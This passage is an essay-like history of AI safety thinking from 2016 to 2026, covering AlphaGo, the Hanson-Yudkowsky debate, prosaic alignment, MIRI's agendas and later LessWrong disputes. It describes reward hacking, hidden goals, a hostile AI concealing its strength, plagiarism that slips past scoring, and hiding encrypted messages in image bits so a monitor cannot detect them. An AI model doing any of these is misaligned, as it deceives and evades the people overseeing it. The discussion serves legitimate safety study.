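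The laptop objection is fair against anyone who infers from the hardware alone. But people have to write a laptop's software, while the evidence about the cortex suggested that it acquires much of its "software" from experience. If so, the question was how many different skills one learning method could acquire. By January 2016, these included recognizing photographs and speech and playing Atari games and Go.

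Readers in the thread also compared how much practice AlphaGo and a human professional had needed. One estimated that a professional might have gone through as many as 100,000 games, or up to 20 million positions, compared with the 160,000 games and 29 million positions AlphaGo had learned from. Others thought 100,000 was too high, since it comes to 27 games a day for ten years. Another pointed out that AlphaGo had gone over each position about 200 times and then played itself about a million times. On any of these figures, AlphaGo learned far less from each game than a person does, which was the strongest sceptical point in the discussion. It is a reason to doubt that the method would work where examples are scarce, but it has little bearing on fields where they are plentiful, such as written language.

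One commenter had no patience with any of this. "EY has spoken, we are done here."

### Yudkowsky during the Lee Sedol match

The match began in Seoul on 9 March 2016. The day before, users of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

Yudkowsky wrote most of *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) after the second game and posted it during the third. Professional commentators had thought Lee was doing well until late in the first two games, but Yudkowsky suspected that Lee had been steadily losing from early on, unnoticed. AlphaGo's training rewarded winning regardless of the margin, so it would give up territory for a slightly better chance of winning by half a point. People expected strong play to produce a visible lead because strong human play does.

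He had made a similar point about smiling faces, that a machine pursues what its reward specifies and drops whatever merely used to accompany it. But DeepMind did want AlphaGo to win, and the rules of Go define winning exactly, so the reward matched DeepMind's intention. Go could therefore test how well a network pursues a goal, but not whether people can give it the right one.

The post also made a new argument, that even complete access to a smarter machine's plans might not help people judge them. Human experts could not predict AlphaGo's moves, and they could not tell that the moves were good even after seeing them. Yudkowsky imagined people in the eleventh century who want to cool their houses and find the design of an air conditioner. They would throw it away because they know nothing about how pressure relates to heat.

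This problem is separate from the opacity of networks. Chess programs had been better than any human for years, and most used hand-written evaluation formulas. A grandmaster could read those formulas and still not see why a move was good. The argument therefore also counts against Yudkowsky's own hopes for a hand-designed Friendly AI. People could read its goals, but they would not understand its plans and would have to trust the goals.

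He thought the structure of the game explained why AlphaGo seemed to hide its strength until the end, as he expected a hostile AI to do. The program probably did not know it was playing against a person.

In his post about the match, Yudkowsky had written that AI is "either overwhelmingly stupider or overwhelmingly smarter than you", and had joked that Go programs were level with the best humans for a week in late January. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game to Lee Sedol with some very bad moves, he added a note saying that the loss had surprised him and had at least partly invalidated the post. He now thought that machines might spend longer than he had supposed being better than people while still having flaws that people can exploit.

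He called this condition "superhuman with bugs". MIRI had not thought much about it, partly because it depends on the details of the machine, and partly because it arises only if an AI does little or no self-improvement, a case that MIRI was "only just starting" to consider. The remark suggests that earlier thinking had mostly assumed a self-improving AI, which would find and fix its own bugs so quickly that they would hardly matter. A trained network does not rewrite itself, so its bugs stay until somebody trains them away, and they can last a long time. In 2023 an amateur beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 14 games out of 15 with a trick that researchers had found using software.

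### Insight against content

Yudkowsky also took the match as evidence in his debate with Hanson. In 2008 the two had disagreed about whether one small group could leap far ahead of everyone else, and MIRI later collected their debate in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson expected most of a machine's ability to come from a large amount of content, meaning knowledge, tools and specialised parts that many firms would build and trade. He thought architecture, the overall design, mattered much less. He therefore defended Cyc, the hand-typed knowledge base. On this view, AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and people had to enter enough knowledge for them to start learning by reading.

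Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights mattered most. His favourite evidence was that a fairly small change in brain design separates humans from chimpanzees, yet made an enormous difference. Hanson answered that this was a one-off gain, which came from people becoming able to accumulate culture.

By March 2016 Yudkowsky thought "everything about AlphaGo" had supported his side of a 2008 disagreement with Hanson. Yudkowsky had pointed out then that AI companies did not trade modules, and Hanson had replied that this would change as AI improved. Yudkowsky observed that AI had since improved and companies still did not trade modules. DeepMind had reused one well-known search method for AlphaGo and built the rest from scratch, without buying parts from the companies that sold Go programs or using many of the refinements in the best free ones. Yudkowsky also pointed to the Atari system, a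 single design that had learned dozens of games without help from experts in any of them.

Hanson was not persuaded. He argued that a small, secretive team in one firm can sometimes make a big jump in a single product, although most gains come from many small improvements. Nations grow much more steadily because the jumps average out across thousands of products. He thought an AGI would be more like a nation than a Go program, because it would need to be competent at nearly everything an economy does. He asked the other side to collect data on many software projects and show that AI projects were unusually general and unusually prone to big jumps.

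Hanson was right that a Go program is narrow, and that a jump in one narrow skill is weak evidence of a jump in all of them. The Atari results were harder for him to answer, because DQN learned both boxing and pinball without being designed for either. But each trained copy could play only one game, so only the method was general, and Hanson could reply that many methods are general.

### Should MIRI change course?

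During the match, one LessWrong reader wrote in *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* that Yudkowsky "was probably wrong to bet against" neural networks, and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach.

In their answers, MIRI's sympathisers justified the bet. One said that MIRI was always going to be at a disadvantage in a race to AGI because it was small and had to choose a design that people could reliably make Friendly, while everyone else could choose whatever worked best. The same commenter thought MIRI's research was a gamble that a contrarian approach would turn out to be easier than the mainstream one, and said this was "looking increasingly unlikely but still not impossible". Another called the criticism hindsight bias, arguing that it had been reasonable to hedge against neural networks failing.

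"Hedge" is a generous word, because a hedge is a small bet against one's main expectation, and in 2016 MIRI was only beginning to study the kind of AI that its critics expected. But the defence does separate two of the claims about neural networks. Someone could believe that neural networks would reach AGI first and still work on something else because they thought nobody could make neural networks safe. Muehlhauser had said roughly that in 2013.

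A third reader argued that AI research looked more incremental and predictable than people on the site had thought, and that the main danger was probably not a genius in a garage. The reader said somebody should study how well modern networks generalise, predict which abilities would come next, and work out which parts of Friendliness they would make easy or hard, and asked whether anyone at MIRI was doing that.

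The discouraging reply was that MIRI had built its reputation among mathematicians and decision theorists, and that machine-learning researchers had no incentive to stop racing for the next milestone and work on the hard parts of safety. This was a realistic description of 2016, but some machine-learning researchers began publishing on safety that same year despite the lack of incentive.

Commenters in the thread took Paul Christiano's alternative most seriously. He meant it to work with whichever method of building AI proved most successful. A commenter who is evidently Christiano set what he called a lower bar than MIRI's. The AI need not understand human values completely, but it has to want to defer to people about them, as an employee who thinks a hundred times faster than the boss but is hopeless at philosophy can still defer to the boss on philosophical questions.

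Christiano's critic asked how such an employee would even recognise a philosophical question. The critic imagined an AI that gets an offer to merge with another company's AI. It has to decide quickly, cannot evaluate some of the arguments, and warns its owner not to read them in case they manipulate him. Christiano suggested training the AI on made-up cases like this beforehand, when there is no hurry. He added that if a learning system could not handle such questions, nobody was likely to write a program by hand that could. Yudkowsky had taken the opposite view in 1998, when he wrote that somebody would have to program thought by hand.

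### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said AlphaGo could probably learn Go from scratch by playing against itself. He expected this to take longer than learning from human games, maybe a few months, because a program that starts by playing at random needs a lot of trial and error.

It took days. DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. The earlier program had separate policy and value networks and received a few features that people had designed. AlphaGo Zero has a single network that gives both move probabilities and a prediction of the winner, and its only input is the position of the stones. Training goes round a loop:

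1. The network starts with random weights, so its first moves are random too.
2. It plays against itself. Before each move, a tree search like AlphaGo's uses the network's probabilities and predictions to look ahead, without the fast playouts to the end of the game.
3. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone. If the network gives a move 25%, and the search spends 60% of its tries on it, the new target for that move is 60%.
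4. When the game ends, the result becomes the target for the network's predictions of the winner.
5. Training moves the network towards both targets, the improved network makes the next search stronger, and the loop repeats.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that, after 36 hours of training, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It later beat that version 100 games to 0.

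The self-play loop works because Go has exact rules and every game ends with a clear result, which is not true of most real-world problems. Knowing the rules lets the program look ahead without error, and clear results let it generate as much training data as its computers allow. Moravec and Bostrom had expected human input to matter less as computers got faster. In Go, the program ended up needing only the rules, without hand-designed features or examples of human play.

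### The exchange of October 2017

Two days after the announcement, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the result was further evidence against Hanson. Centuries of opening sequences and tactics were exactly the accumulated content that was supposed to prevent sudden gains, and DeepMind had built a stronger program without them. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating professionals to being far beyond them, "just because that's what happens when you improve and simplify the architecture". In 2008 he had expected such speed only from a machine that improved itself, but it now appeared that something like an intelligence explosion could happen without self-improvement.

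In the post, he also wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains".

He explained that reality had turned out to be more extreme than he was, and even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. This makes it sound as if his mistake was being too cautious about his own theory. That is fair as far as speed goes, because he had expected large jumps but underestimated this one.

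But the scale leaves out another way in which Yudkowsky was wrong. A simple architecture that learns everything supports his side of the argument with Hanson, but it counts against what he wrote from 1998 to 2002. He had mocked AI researchers for hoping that one simple principle would produce most of intelligence, and had planned a mind whose parts programmers would design one by one. He and Hanson had both expected people to put in a great deal by hand. Hanson thought it would be knowledge and Yudkowsky thought it would be structure, but AlphaGo Zero needed very little of either. Yudkowsky's 2017 post does not mention this. One game of perfect information was hardly enough to settle how much has to be put in by hand, but that question matters more than the argument with Hanson for judging whether he had been wrong about neural networks.

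Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple general tools exist. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more, like the methods computer scientists already had for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, which are simple, general and far better than people. In his experience of software, solving most real problems takes a complicated combination of such tools, and managing the complexity is the hard part. If AGI needed only one more tool, its discoverer might leap ahead of the world, but he saw no sign that only one was missing. He had estimated that reaching human level might take centuries, because progress averaged over all tasks had been so slow.

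His readers pressed him on whether he was giving the evidence no weight. He answered that he was counting it as the difference between knowing N simple general tools and knowing N + 1. But this answer treats all tools as equal. A method that learns to recognise images, play Atari games and play Go has a wider range than one that sorts lists, and several commenters thought the tools' range had grown.

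A commenter who had talked to MIRI's staff about this expected the first AGI to be much more complicated than existing systems, though he thought it would acquire all its abilities more or less together. He argued that people never evolved separate brain parts for physics, chemistry and programming, so there was no reason to expect separate programs for them. A defender of Hanson's view replied that a toolbox has no special tool for building wardrobes but is still a set of separate tools. The commenter also worried about the first AGI being a messy kluge, because people probably can't make a machine safe if they don't understand its core algorithms. This was an old premise of MIRI's, and it had not changed after AlphaGo Zero.

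Yudkowsky described AlphaGo Zero's training loop as "Paul-Christiano-style capability amplification". Christiano's idea was to take a weak AI that people trust, give it help (more time, say, or many copies of itself to consult), and then train a new AI to do unaided what the old one could do only with help. In AlphaGo Zero, the help is the search. Christiano agreed that month that the program was a nice demonstration of the strategy. It demonstrated how the strategy makes an AI stronger, but Christiano's scheme also needs each new AI to stay aligned with its overseers' goals. AlphaGo Zero didn't have to solve that problem, because the rules of Go determine who wins however strong the program becomes.

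A commenter who leaned towards Hanson said two things would change his mind. One was a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform after all. The other was a long run of AI systems that became steadily more capable without becoming more complicated, of which AlphaGo Zero might be the first or might be a fluke. Hanson appears to have replied that this was a reasonable statement of the evidence that mattered. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with largely the same design as its predecessor and more than a hundred times as many weights. It could do many things its predecessor could not.

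## 2014 to 2020: safety research moves to machine learning

In May 2016, seven weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, MIRI announced that half of its research team would work on the safety of machine-learning systems. In June a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of safety problems that anyone who trained neural networks could experiment on. In November Paul Christiano made the general case for this kind of work, now called prosaic alignment, which assumes that engineers will build AGI with methods like today's machine learning.

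### Christiano's case for studying ordinary methods

Christiano used "prosaic AGI" to mean a machine that can replicate human behaviour and is built without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Developers would take existing methods, most likely reinforcement learning, and run them with far more computing power, adjusting the settings until they worked. A few years earlier, Christiano had worked on MIRI's problem of how a machine can trust its own reasoning, which concerns a very different kind of machine. He now saw no convincing argument against prosaic AGI and put its probability at more than 10%.

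Despite this modest forecast, he thought prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of safety research, in large part because of timing. He guessed that an hour of research is perhaps ten times as valuable if AGI arrives within 15 years as it is if AGI arrives later, and he thought an early AGI was much more likely to be prosaic than a late one. Suppose, using arbitrary figures, that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and that an early AGI has a 30% chance of being prosaic and a late one 5%. The overall chance of prosaic AGI is then 6% + 4% = 10%. If the early cases count ten times as much, prosaic AGI's share of the total weight is (60 + 4) ÷ (200 + 80), or about 23%.

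Shane Legg had said in 2011 that nobody could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work. Christiano thought that if prosaic AGI was plausible, people might already know enough. He argued that even if every possible design needed its own safety method, and the likeliest design had only a 25% chance of being the right one, safety work on that design would have a one in four chance of being useful. Waiting to find out which design was right would therefore make the work at most four times as efficient.

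His example of what could go wrong was a company run by a reinforcement learner that maximises profit. It might beat human firms at making widgets, and also at influencing governments and extorting people. The shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled its hardware and its reward, and the law could restrain it as long as it was weak. But nobody knew how to train a system to pursue the shareholders' real interests instead of an easily calculated number. Several ideas existed, but nobody could have turned any of them into code.

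Some people at MIRI thought nobody could make prosaic AGI safe, and that humanity would be in deep trouble if it built AGI before understanding intelligence much better. Christiano answered that it is hard to show a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out every solution anyone might ever think of. He added that if the problem was hopeless, AI researchers needed to know, because they would have to agree to build something else or slow down. This is a good argument for having somebody try, but trying is a weaker way to find out that the problem is hopeless, since a few years without a solution would look much the same whether the problem was impossible or just difficult.

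### The robot and the vase

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, deliberately left superintelligence out. They thought extreme scenarios led to needlessly speculative discussion, and that people could learn more from accidents with ordinary machine learning. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean (side effects).
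- Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera (reward hacking).
- It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep phones, but it can't ask people about every object it finds (oversight).
- It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (exploration).
- It learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous in a factory (changed surroundings).

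The vase example shows why the problems on the list are harder than they look. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses a point for every second it takes. The straight path takes four seconds and goes through the vase, and going around takes six. The robot scores 6 points if it breaks the vase and 4 if it doesn't. The designer can fix this by subtracting 5 points for a broken vase, but the room also has sockets, walls and other people's laptops, and nobody will think of everything in advance.

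Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty for doing damage. The simplest version penalizes the robot for any difference between the room's current state and its starting state, but the robot would then also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still. This leaves out changes that were going to happen anyway, but standing still is not always harmless, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the robot describes the room, since a spinning fan can count as either constant or constantly changing.

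"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalizing a robot for being able to do damage, so that it wouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it meant no harm. Empowerment, an existing mathematical measure, captures how precisely an agent's choices control its future. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. A robot penalized for empowerment might also break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

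Reward hacking is a small-scale version of the smiley-face problem, but a graduate student can test for such failures in a simulated robot, for example by counting the vases it breaks. Experiments like this made the subject respectable and gave researchers practical work, though a simulated robot that learns not to break vases is weak evidence of how a machine much more intelligent than its designers would behave. None of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about interpreting what a network has learned, although the difficulty of doing so had been Yudkowsky's main complaint about neural networks in 2006.

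### MIRI's agenda for learning systems

MIRI gave deep learning as its reason for changing plans. MIRI (2016) wrote that recent progress suggested fairly simple approaches inspired by neural networks "can be very powerful and general", and asked what would happen if such techniques produced AGI. MIRI called the project "an initial inquiry" and spent the rest of its time on the mathematical agenda of 2014. Jessica Taylor, who led the project, listed as an assumption in slides for an August workshop that AGI might arrive within 20 years (MIRI, 2016).

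Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight problems. The first returns to the story of the Army's tanks, in a version where the network has to tell Soviet tanks from American ones and all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine. Yudkowsky had once told the story as a warning about neural networks. The 2016 paper uses it to introduce the problem of building a classifier that notices when its training examples fit more than one answer, and asks somebody.

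They discussed a method called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps a list of every rule that fits its examples so far. When all the rules give the same answer for a new picture, the learner gives that answer. When they give different answers, it asks a person and crosses off the rules that were wrong. In the tank example, two rules might fit the training pictures, one about the type of tank and one about brightness. They give different answers for an American tank on a sunny day, so the learner asks, and the person's answer eliminates the brightness rule. If the list starts with a hundred rules and one of them is right, the learner never gives a wrong answer and asks at most 99 questions, because each question removes at least one rule.

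The method depends on the list of candidate rules the learner starts with. In the earlier example, there are 512 possible pictures of three by three pixels and 2⁵¹² rules for sorting them. If the learner starts with all of those rules, then for any unlabelled picture, half the remaining rules classify it as a yes and half as a no. The learner has to ask about all 512 pictures and never becomes able to predict a label. A learner with a short list asks few questions, but the list may not include the right rule, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Taylor and colleagues noted that efficient versions existed only for simple kinds of rule, and that somebody would have to extend the method to neural networks.

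Another of the problems is about supervision. Suppose people train a system to write original novels by scoring what it writes. The easiest way to score well may be to reword an existing novel, and even a reader much cleverer than the system could miss this, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect. Christiano had suggested having the system submit a report with each novel, listing the books it borrows from, and rewarding an informative report during training even if it lowers the novel's score. But the designers have to know what to ask for, and a list of borrowed books won't reveal a form of cheating that nobody has thought of.

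In another example, one system draws pictures of cats and a second checks that the first isn't passing messages to an accomplice. The first system can hide an encrypted message in the least important bit of each colour value. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million of these bits, enough for a short novel. The bits would have been random anyway, and encrypted text looks random to anyone without the key, so the second system can't detect the message, however intelligent it is.

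Taylor and colleagues called neural networks "powerful but opaque" and described work on making them more transparent as a good first step. Yudkowsky, who in 2006 had treated opacity as a reason to build something else, had now coauthored a plan that accepted opaque systems and looked for ways to supervise them. But MIRI did not consider this the most promising way to get a safe AI. In a discussion headed *MIRI update and fundraising case*, someone answering for the project said it assumed "a relatively pessimistic scenario" in which AGI would arrive soon and AI technology would not be much more principled than deep learning.

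### New people and new money

In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity, held a conference in Puerto Rico and circulated an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Many well-known machine-learning researchers signed it. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were each spending about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), so the gift equaled about five years of their combined spending. GiveWell's scientific advisers on the subject, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, recommended research on machines that learn their goals instead of having people write them in. They were also two of the six people who wrote the cleaning-robot paper. They had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, and machine learning was already their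 field. Much of the shift was therefore a change in who did safety research, and less of it came from people who changed their minds, such as Christiano and Taylor's group, though nobody seems to have counted. Some money still went to MIRI, which in August 2016 reported a $300,000 donation, its second-largest ever, and argued that without its work almost everyone would neglect the most long-term and least understood parts of the problem (MIRI 2016).

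*2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018) raised the concern that the growing field depended too heavily on one person at what was probably its most important funder.

### MIRI looks for a different foundation

Research on learning systems was central to MIRI's plans only briefly. In 2017 MIRI began exploring new research directions while continuing its older mathematical work, according to *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017). By 2020 these new directions had been its largest focus for several years.

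MIRI's *2018 Update*, published under the name of its director, Nate Soares, explains that its new research was meant to find a low-level foundation for AI that was transparent from the start and could replace gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. MIRI hoped this foundation would be as widely applicable as gradient descent without being symbolic AI. Soares thought that even great progress on making current systems more robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles "too opaque to align in practice". He did not expect the new methods to match neural networks in speed or efficiency, or to classify pictures of cats any time soon.

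MIRI wanted what Soares called deconfusion, which means reaching the point where people can think about a subject without talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity. At ten he was puzzled that infinity plus eight is still infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 would have been. By twenty he no longer was, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts. He thought ideas like "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI were still as poorly understood as infinity had been in 1700. Researchers could pass on better concepts to whoever was about to build AGI.

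Hardly anyone outside could judge how this was going, because MIRI had decided to keep most of its results to itself by default. One reason was that a better understanding of safe AI might also help people to build unsafe AI. Soares compared two possibilities:

- Safety research might turn out like interval arithmetic, which works with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. It will report that the square root of something between 3.9 and 4.1 lies between 1.97 and 2.03. This prevents some errors and gives nobody a faster computer.
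- It might turn out like probability theory, which can't classify a picture by itself but helped people to invent the machine learning that can.

Soares reported that MIRI's researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private, but he admitted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people, get criticism and raise money. MIRI could accept these drawbacks and stop publishing partly because the money that paid outsiders for machine learning research had also made its own funding less of a problem than before the 2015 Puerto Rico conference.

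Soares had revised his forecast. He wrote that many people at MIRI were somewhat alarmed by the speed of machine learning, and that humanity could probably "hill-climb its way to AGI" without understanding what it was doing, as evolution had. But he still thought opaque systems were the wrong thing to build. Christiano and Taylor's group had changed what they worked on after changing their forecast, whereas Soares saw faster progress in machine learning as a reason to hurry up with the alternative.

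Soares conceded in a footnote that the easiest way to an unsafe AGI may go through the descendants of deep learning, and that the easiest way to a safe one may too. He also noted that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's work would matter mostly for what it could contribute directly to deep-learning systems.

### The hard part

Soares again used evolution to explain his doubts about work on trained systems. Natural selection shaped humans only to pass on their genes, yet they want ice cream and video games, and use birth control. Training a large network to pursue X may similarly produce a system that pursues something merely correlated with X during training. If so, researchers can spend years improving a network's measurable behaviour without learning anything about its goals.

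In 2018, Yudkowsky objected that, in his amplification plan, Christiano reasoned as if training a system to do X produced a system that does X. Yudkowsky thought it actually produces a system that mostly does X, with odd exceptions, and that a plan combining many such systems may accumulate their exceptions. In a later post, Soares wrote that most research neglected what he called the "hard bit". He expected an AI's abilities at some point to start working in many kinds of new situations while its good behaviour failed to carry over, which would break safety measures that had worked until then.

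Christiano had a milder picture of what could go wrong and a different idea of success. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he says that people would get several chances to recover if one thing failed. He thought the safety problems were reasonably likely to be easy, because many problems about algorithms turn out to be either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible. He thought MIRI would be satisfied only by a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. He wanted to leave the next generation of intelligent machines in at least as good a position as people had been in when they built them, so that the machines could deal with the generation after that.

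The hundred years are little comfort if AGI arrives in ten, and Christiano himself thought it might come within 10 to 20. But his argument doesn't depend on the problem being easy. Companies were going to train large neural networks whatever MIRI thought of them, and a safety method for a different kind of machine would help only if somebody built that machine or if the ideas carried over. MIRI's argument is strongest on the limits of experiments. However many tests succeed on systems that people can still control, they can't show how a method will do on the first system people can't control. Neither side could offer an experiment that would have persuaded the other.

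### "Largely failed"

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the new directions had made limited progress. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Part of the reason was that they felt they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might come and how hard they thought the problem was. Soares wasn't sure whether to blame "implementation failures on our part", the difficulty of the subject or "flaws in the underlying theory".

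This is honest, but it gives little help in deciding whether a transparent foundation for AI is possible. MIRI had published so little that outsiders could not tell whether the idea was bad or had been carried out badly, and Soares said he couldn't either. The failure counts against the hope, which went back to Yudkowsky's first designs, that a small group could work out an understandable alternative before the rest of the field got to AGI. A shortage of money was not the obvious cause. MIRI spent more than $7.4 million that year, up from about $1 million in 2015, and $4.38 million of its income came from Open Philanthropy. That foundation grew out of GiveWell, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky had publicly declined to recommend MIRI in 2012.

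Even after the disappointment, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most proposals from other researchers, and said that whatever they tried next would probably not resemble what was popular elsewhere. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 ideas, and others looked for new ones.

Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017 and joined OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021). MIRI's researchers never all held the same views. One of them, Evan Hubinger, spent much of 2020 writing a comparison of the eleven leading prosaic alignment proposals for building safe advanced AI.

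## 2020 to 2026: the argument over whether the early writers were wrong

Language models improved quickly after GPT-3 came out in 2020, and readers went back to Yudkowsky's old essays to see how badly he had misjudged neural networks. This mattered because by 2022 he was saying that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and some people believed him partly because they trusted his judgement. If he had been wrong about which approach to AI would work, he might be wrong about the danger too.

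### What the essays of 2007 and 2008 predicted

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the charge in a series of comments on LessWrong. He pointed out that Yudkowsky, in one essay, had made fun of people excited about neural networks, and that neural networks had since done extremely well. Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky was telling people to judge a design by its technical details instead of the camp it came from, and that the same essay includes an admiring account of a robot controlled by a neural network. A third commenter replied that Yudkowsky admired the robot because its builders knew how its small network worked, which fits the view that AGI would have to come from a design people understood.

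Turner then collected the most dismissive passages. For each one, he asked how likely Yudkowsky would have been to write it if he had expected neural networks to work, and how likely if he hadn't. If a sceptic is twice as likely as a believer to write a given passage, someone who starts at even odds should move to 2 to 1 that the writer was a sceptic after one such passage, and to 8 to 1 after three. That calculation assumes the passages are independent. Yudkowsky was repeating one complaint about hype, so the later passages should count for less. Turner's conclusion still seems right to me as a reading of the tone, because these are odd things to write for someone who thought the method was about to succeed.

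There is some evidence on the other side. In another 2008 essay Yudkowsky wrote that a neural network that works will turn out to have the structure of probability theory, whatever its builders say about it. He gave the example of a unit that does exactly the same calculation as naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each symptom as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose one patient in five has an infection, so the odds are 1 to 4, and that fever is four times as common among infected patients and cough twice as common. For a patient with both, the odds are ¼ × 4 × 2 = 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A unit can get there by adding logarithms:

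−1.39 (prior odds) + 1.39 (fever) + 0.69 (cough) = 0.69

An S-shaped function then turns 0.69 back into 67%. Yudkowsky guessed that this was one reason such functions worked well in neural networks.

He used the observation against people who boasted that their networks were beyond logic. Another LessWrong reader made a similar observation about training but drew the opposite lesson. He recalled realising, some time between 2010 and 2014, that gradient descent with a few simple tricks reasonably approximates probabilistic inference and does not get stuck in poor solutions when the network is large enough. That convinced him that big networks would work.

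Turner's main opponent defended Yudkowsky without claiming that he had foreseen any of this. He argued that the networks of the 1970s and of 2007 did fail to produce general intelligence, and that people needed other things before they succeeded. This is partly true. Networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer scaled badly, and researchers had to find better layouts, such as the ones they used for images. But they did not need a theory of intelligence, and much of the later progress came from making a general layout bigger.

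Turner thought the defence made the criticism of neural networks trivial, since nobody expects AGI from an experiment that has already failed. He thought the question was whether the research was promising. His opponent then agreed with Turner that the essays are evidence against Yudkowsky's taste in research, at least about what will work, though not necessarily about what people can make safe.

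Other readers argued about whether people have to understand something before they can build it. Yudkowsky had written that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it. One reader brought up the Montgolfier brothers, who built a working hot-air balloon while believing that the smoke held it up. Their theory was wrong, but they had watched things float over fires and could keep trying. Another reader replied that gradient descent, rather than a person, designs a modern network's abilities, and does so without understanding anything. It needs enormous amounts of data and computing power, which is what Yudkowsky would have predicted for building something blindly. That supports his general point about efficiency but not his forecast, because companies turned out to be able to pay for the inefficiency.

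### Whether he might have known and kept quiet

Turner's opponent also suggested that if Yudkowsky had seen the potential of neural networks, he would probably not have written about it publicly, because he thought such systems were dangerous and didn't want to encourage people to build them. So it is unclear how much the lack of a prediction should count against him.

Turner replied that someone with a dangerous secret should say nothing, since mocking neural networks in public draws attention to them. The mockery would also have been dishonest if Yudkowsky privately expected them to work. If he was hiding his opinion, silence was at least as likely as mockery, so the mockery gives no special support to the theory that he was hiding it.

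The second is that a person can make a secret prediction and still get credit for it. They run the written prediction through a hash function and publish only the result, a string of characters that nobody can turn back into the prediction. Years later they publish the prediction itself, and anyone can check that it produces the same string. Nobody in the argument knew of any such string from Yudkowsky. Turner argued that if a successful hashed prediction would have raised people's opinion of Yudkowsky, then the absence of one has to lower it.

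This follows from probability theory, but the effect may be small. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that Yudkowsky privately foresaw the success of deep learning, and thinks there is a 30% chance that he would have left a hashed prediction if so. Then the absence of one leaves

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%.

Turner's opponent doubted that real people should keep score this way. He preferred to take credit from people who predict wrongly, give it to people who predict correctly, and leave alone anyone who made no prediction. Under that rule, Yudkowsky would lose no credit for making no prediction, though his jokes might still count against him.

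I find the secrecy theory hard to believe because, at a private meeting with machine-learning researchers in October 2013, he asked whether neural networks had lost.

### Gwern's account

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who argued early on that making networks larger would keep working, gave a more forgiving version of the history. By his account, Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work. He objected mainly that they were black boxes and would be insanely difficult to make safe enough to hold power over humanity. Gwern thought Yudkowsky was wrong about the timing, as were Gwern himself and nearly every other LessWrong reader who looked at neural networks.

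Gwern says it is hard to convey how unimpressive neural networks were in 2008. He was interested in them then because he thought it obvious that, since people are neural networks, neural networks must be able to reach general intelligence. But even Jürgen Schmidhuber, who promoted his own laboratory's work as loudly as anyone, could point to little more than wins in contests on simple handwritten digits. A reader objected that Geoffrey Hinton had already shown something remarkable in a 2007 lecture at Google. Without using labels, Hinton trained a stack of shrinking layers to compress pictures of digits and a mirror-image stack to reconstruct them. He then needed only a small ordinary network to name the digits. Learning without labels meant that a network could use far more data. Someone who took the lecture seriously could have seen a sign of what was coming, although the system still only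 read digits.

Gwern was hard on the people who had been more optimistic. In Gwern's assessment, Shane Legg did best because his date was roughly right, but half of his confidence came from neuroscience discoveries that DeepMind's later systems hardly used. Hans Moravec also did well, although he paid too little attention to training and expected robots too soon. Gwern also revisited what Dario Amodei said at the 2013 meeting, and thought his idea that networks would mostly lack goals, or would be easy to confine to answering questions, had not held up, though his later belief in "a big blob of compute" had.

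A reader disagreed with this last verdict, saying that language models had turned out more like question-answering oracles than people expected. Gwern answered that they had turned out more like humans, who need decades of training to behave like oracles and still do it poorly. The reader had a point, since models at the time mostly just answered questions. Companies have since trained models to act on their own for hours, so Gwern's view has held up better.

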